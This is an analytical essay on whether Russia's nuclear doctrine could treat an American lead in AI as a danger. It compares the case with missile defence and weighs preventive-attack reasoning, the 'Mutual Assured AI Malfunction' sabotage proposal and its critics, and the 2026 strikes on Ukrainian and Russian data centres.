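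The entries also differ in how early they apply. Paragraph 15(b) covers the "possession and deployment" of weapons, while 15(d) covers the "development and deployment" of missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space. Russia can therefore treat an orbiting interceptor as a danger while the United States is still developing it. But no entry applies as early as the training of an AI model that might later help to design the interceptor.

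Moscow could still call the lead itself a danger without amending the doctrine. Paragraph 15 lists ten "main" dangers, which implies that there are others. Under paragraph 16(b), nuclear deterrence should adapt to new dangers, so the armed forces could respond to American AI by moving launchers more often or keeping more submarines at sea.

If relations collapsed and the United States put its forces on alert, Moscow might reasonably see a military threat, and American AI would make it more frightening. But the alert would be the reason Moscow saw a threat, since the United States already had the AI beforehand.

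The text also leaves unclear what happens if a private company holds the lead, since a potential adversary under paragraph 9 is a state or a coalition of states. In August 2026, Dmitry Medvedev said that the largest Western AI companies carry out their governments' policies and are hostile to Russia, according to RIA Novosti. On that view, a company's models could count as its government's own.

### Conditions for use and how Putin could change them

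Each of the five conditions in paragraph 19 describes an event, such as a missile launch or an attack. A lead in AI builds up over months or years and need not involve any such event. Paragraph 19 also doesn't call its conditions the "main" ones, so the argument for including unlisted dangers doesn't apply to unlisted conditions.

Paragraph 8 allows Russia to adjust the whole document in response to external and internal factors that affect its defence needs. Putin could add AI by decree at any time.

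Russia could add AI to the doctrine's list of dangers in a few words, but adding it to the conditions for nuclear use would be much harder, because the drafters would have to say when the condition applied. If they wrote "decisive superiority in artificial intelligence", critics could soon ask whether the United States already had it and why Russia had done nothing. If they chose a technical limit, such as a training run above a certain size, American companies might pass it through ordinary business, and Russia might not find out. A condition about AI-directed interference with nuclear forces would be easier to apply, but the command clause already covers most such interference.

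The doctrine's rules for threatening to use nuclear weapons are looser than its rules for using them. Under paragraph 21, the president may inform other governments of Russia's "readiness" to employ nuclear weapons, and the paragraph does not limit such messages to cases in which a condition for use applies. Putin could send Washington a nuclear warning about AI without breaking the doctrine, although acting on it would break the doctrine.

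### The missile defence precedent

Russia has once before faced a growing American capability that involved no attack, in missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet missile defences very small, so that each country could still retaliate against the other. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to get past missile defences.

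Moscow's position hardened after Washington proposed to put missile defences in Eastern Europe, and Russian officials increasingly described them as a threat to strategic stability. The 2010 military doctrine listed strategic missile defences among the main military dangers, and the 2014 military doctrine and the nuclear doctrines of 2020 and 2024 also list missile defence. In March 2018 Putin told the Russian parliament about the new delivery systems that Stefanovich sees as Russia's answer, including the Sarmat missile, the Avangard glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

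What the American defence could do at the time hardly justified such an effort. In 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could stop at most 11, and Russia had about 1,500 deployed. Russian planners worried about what the system might become and how it might work after an American first strike. A government that thinks this way would probably react to American AI long before the AI was decisive.

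Russia also threatened force in May 2012, when General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the General Staff, said that it might strike missile defence sites in Europe pre-emptively if the situation worsened. His warning is the closest precedent for a Russian threat over AI, because the sites would not have been used to attack anyone. The United States opened one in Romania in 2016 and another in Poland in 2024. Russia has attacked neither, although its Foreign Ministry said in November 2024 that the Polish base had long been among its priority targets for possible destruction.

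### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both technologies raise the fear that the United States could attack Russia without suffering much in return. Washington can truthfully say that it has other reasons for developing them, and Moscow can answer that intentions change more easily than capabilities.

Almost 16 years passed between the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and Putin's speech, and some of the weapons he presented were still years from service. Russia had time to respond because American interceptors also arrived slowly. But AI models can improve a great deal within months, as the hacking tests of 2026 showed, so a countermeasure that takes ten years to build might face capabilities its designers did not foresee.

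AI capability is also harder to observe than missile defence. Analysts can count interceptor silos in satellite photographs. Data centres are large and hard to conceal too, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes, but the same building may run everyday internet services and train AI. Its size and electricity use show roughly how much computing it does, but not what the resulting model can do. Moscow could object to American missile defence from the day Washington gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. No treaty limits AI, so Moscow would have no such public date.

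The comparison with missile defence is stronger for countermeasures. Russia can overwhelm interceptors with extra warheads and decoys or send weapons around them, and Stefanovich thinks offensive weapons generally have the advantage over defensive ones. No single countermeasure works against AI, since a dummy launcher may fool a satellite but can't protect a communications link from hacking. But AI needs a weapon to destroy a missile in its silo, and Russia could respond to new weapons much as it did to missile defence. Cyberattack is the exception, because Russia might detect nothing before the damage is done.

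### Why Russia might threaten force anyway

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an attack the rival is about to make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If states believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to stop an adversary from getting it.

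Applied to Russia, the argument for a threat of force needs four premises:

1. Russia's leaders believe that the American lead will become decisive.
2. They believe that they can still stop it, but not for much longer.
3. They conclude that neither catching up nor secret sabotage will be enough.
4. They expect Washington to believe the threat and give way.

#### Believing that the lead is decisive

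It would be enough for Russian leaders to think that the United States could soon disarm Russia or dictate terms to it, even if they did not expect American world domination. Washington might promise never to use its advantage in that way, but Russia would have to rely on the promise when it could no longer punish Washington for breaking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think preventive war is most plausible when the leading state will not or cannot credibly commit to restraint.

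Russia's leaders do not talk in public as if they held this belief. Putin said in November 2026 that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. Medvedev said in September that the prospect of AI destroying humanity was vague, though he thought other harm quite likely, according to RT. In November he called AI a new instrument with which "neocolonialists" dominate the peoples of the Global South and East, the Moscow newspaper Vedomosti reported. The colonial vocabulary suggests economic and political dependence more than a disarming strike.

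Their statements are weak evidence of what they privately believe. A government that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to hide this from both Washington and its own citizens.

#### A closing window

If Russia's position is going to get steadily worse, a confrontation now may look better than one in ten years. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war for this reason, or to secure AGI's advantages for themselves.

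Nobody can tell when the last chance to act against an American lead is about to pass. Uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. Russia would probably also get further warning, because the United States would need years to build and launch the hardware to turn a highly capable AI model into a disarming strike. A leader who waits until that hardware appears can act on better evidence.

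A rough calculation shows how sure Russian leaders would have to be before they attacked. Suppose they see a 20% chance that the American lead will end their country's independence, and they regard nuclear war as equally bad. They also think that attacking the American project would halve that chance if it did not start a nuclear war. Waiting then carries a 20% risk of disaster. Attacking carries the risk of nuclear war and, if there is no war, a 10% risk from the lead. Attacking is the better gamble only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 11%. If they put the danger from the lead at 60%, they could accept a chance of war up to about 43%.

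A Russian strike on data centres in the United States would very likely carry a risk of nuclear war above 11%, so leaders who were only worried about American AI would do better to wait. The argument for a strike works only for leaders who are fairly sure that the American lead would destroy them, and they have little reason to be sure of that.

Past decisions about preventive attacks support the same conclusion. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States could if Russia attacked it.

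#### Running out of other options

Russia has poor prospects of catching up, though estimates of how far behind it is vary widely. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that is one of Russia's two main AI developers, puts the gap with American and Chinese leaders at up to nine months, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report. A Kremlin-aligned university puts it at three to five years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The university's estimate is probably safer to rely on, because Sberbank has an AI model to sell and so has reason to understate the gap. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that trouble buying modern chips was the biggest reason for the gap.

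In October Ukrainian drones hit the data centres that housed all three supercomputers belonging to Yandex, Russia's other main AI developer. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that fire and smoke probably seriously damaged the machines. Cleaning the equipment could take months, and replacing ruined chips years. The best of the three ranked 19th in the world before the invasion of Ukraine but had fallen to 101st by the time of the strikes. The Russian industry was already struggling to get enough chips and electricity before the strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

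Russia can keep its ability to retaliate without matching American AI, as long as enough of its warheads survive an attack and reach their targets. Dummy launchers, new driving routines for mobile launchers and extra warheads all help with this, and they are far cheaper than a frontier AI industry. Russia can also wait for China, which has at least as much to fear from an American monopoly and is much better able to compete. If China keeps up, the United States will not have a decisive lead over everyone, and Russia will get part of the benefit without risking a confrontation.

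Sabotage that destroyed one data centre would probably delay an American AI project without ending it, because the company could keep copies of its trained model elsewhere. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that by September Amazon had concluded it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of these sites. Most customers, however, had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

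A Russian leader who thought that hackers and saboteurs could not stop the American project, because the model would survive elsewhere, should expect a missile or air strike to fail for the same reason. Force would be the better choice only if it could hit many sites at once, and an attack on that scale would look like the start of a general war.

#### Making Washington believe it

Russia would be asking the United States to stop something it was already doing. This is harder than deterring a new step, because the American government would have to back down in public and give up an advantage it valued. Moscow would also have trouble checking whether the United States had complied. If Washington closed its largest data centre, the work might continue at ten smaller ones.

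Russia's many nuclear threats since 2022 would make a new one less believable. But a government that really feared for its survival would have more reason to carry out its threat than it had over Kherson. Russia could also start by threatening to fire conventional missiles at an AI site in a third country, which would be easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war with the United States but would put less pressure on Washington.

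The premises also conflict over time. While the American lead is small, Russia can still retaliate, so its threat is believable, but it has little proof that the lead will be decisive. By the time the proof is strong, the United States may be able to destroy or intercept most of Russia's missiles, which would make the threat much less believable. Moscow would have to make its threat between these two points, on evidence that many in Washington and perhaps in Moscow would dispute. In that situation, a conventional threat, or a vague nuclear warning that paragraph 21 would allow, seems much more likely than an ultimatum.

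### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the same fears could produce stability. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. In their view, no great power would let a rival gain sole control of such a system, and each would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would try to gain sole control. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

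In their account, sabotage could escalate by stages. A state would start with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil the training of a model, so that the result was disappointing and nobody knew why. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, though the three think these are probably unnecessary. The last stage is "broader hostilities", in which a state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI. A Russian nuclear threat would belong to this stage.

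Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these stages clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. For the scheme to work, AI projects would have to stay vulnerable, just as the ABM Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles.

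The proposal is mainly about the United States and China. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same idea, says that Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first and could be expected to threaten sabotage if an American monopoly were near. This is a forecast based on Russia's interests, and Putin has announced no such policy. The word "mutual" also fits Russia poorly, because Russia has few advanced AI projects for the United States to sabotage. Washington would have to deter Russian sabotage by threatening something else, which would quickly move the dispute towards the more dangerous stages.

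#### Objections to the proposal

The AI Frontiers guest article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. This is a serious objection. If Russian intelligence missed a breakthrough, sabotage would come too late. If it mistook an ordinary commercial model for the beginning of superintelligence, Russia might provoke a needless crisis. Nuclear retaliation doesn't depend on this kind of forecast, since a state knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack.

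Another critique, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that the scheme doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A state that expects sabotage can gain by hiding its project or spreading it over many sites. Its rival then has a reason to attack earlier, while it can still find the project. The paper argues that this uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely.

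In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the criticism by arguing that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to endanger their survival, even if nobody had proposed a policy. Stabilising measures, they argue, could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a fair answer to people who think the proposal creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of judging when a project is about to become dangerous.

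Researchers at RAND have suggested relying less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever an adversary's AI makes possible, rather than stake everything on winning the race or try to slow it. For Russia, resilience would mean protecting its nuclear forces, which it already knows how to do, instead of guessing how far American laboratories have got.

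#### A war over data centres

Russia and Ukraine have given the idea an early, imperfect test. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026), whose title quotes Russia's Defence Ministry, reports that from late September 2026 Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine. On 8 October Ukraine hit a Yandex data centre in the Ryazan region, and Volodymyr Zelensky presented the strike as a response in kind. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) reports that a week later Putin said the Ukrainians "started it" and should have thought about the consequences.

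Both countries knew that their own data centres were exposed, but neither held back. Each strike led to retaliation, the opposite of what the sabotage proposal is supposed to achieve. But the two were already at war and bombing each other's refineries and power stations, so adding data centres to the targets changed little. Neither was trying to stop the other from building superintelligence. The episode is better evidence that conventional attacks on AI infrastructure need not lead to nuclear use, even when they destroy some of Russia's best computers.

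### What Russian officials have threatened

No Russian official appears to have publicly threatened force, nuclear or conventional, to stop another country from developing AI. Putin threatened Ukraine in October over attacks on data centres in Russia, not over any country's progress in AI.

Russian complaints about American AI have so far been diplomatic. In September 2026 Donald Trump announced that his government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called the change a cause for concern in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He linked it to an American strategy of technological dominance, and objected that a few states and corporations were gathering more and more of the world's technology and resources. He also complained about sanctions, the digital divide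 and the loss of human control over important decisions. He did not mention strategic stability or Russia's nuclear forces in these remarks.

Medvedev's comments are more revealing, because he threatens nuclear strikes more readily than almost anyone in Moscow. Yet in September he said that governments should try to agree on principles for using AI, and predicted that corporate greed would prevent an agreement.

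This could change once Russian officials have something specific to object to. Russian generals began to threaten American missile defence sites in Europe only after Washington had proposed locations for them. An orbiting interceptor or a satellite network built to track mobile launchers would give them a similar target, and paragraph 15 already covers the interceptor.
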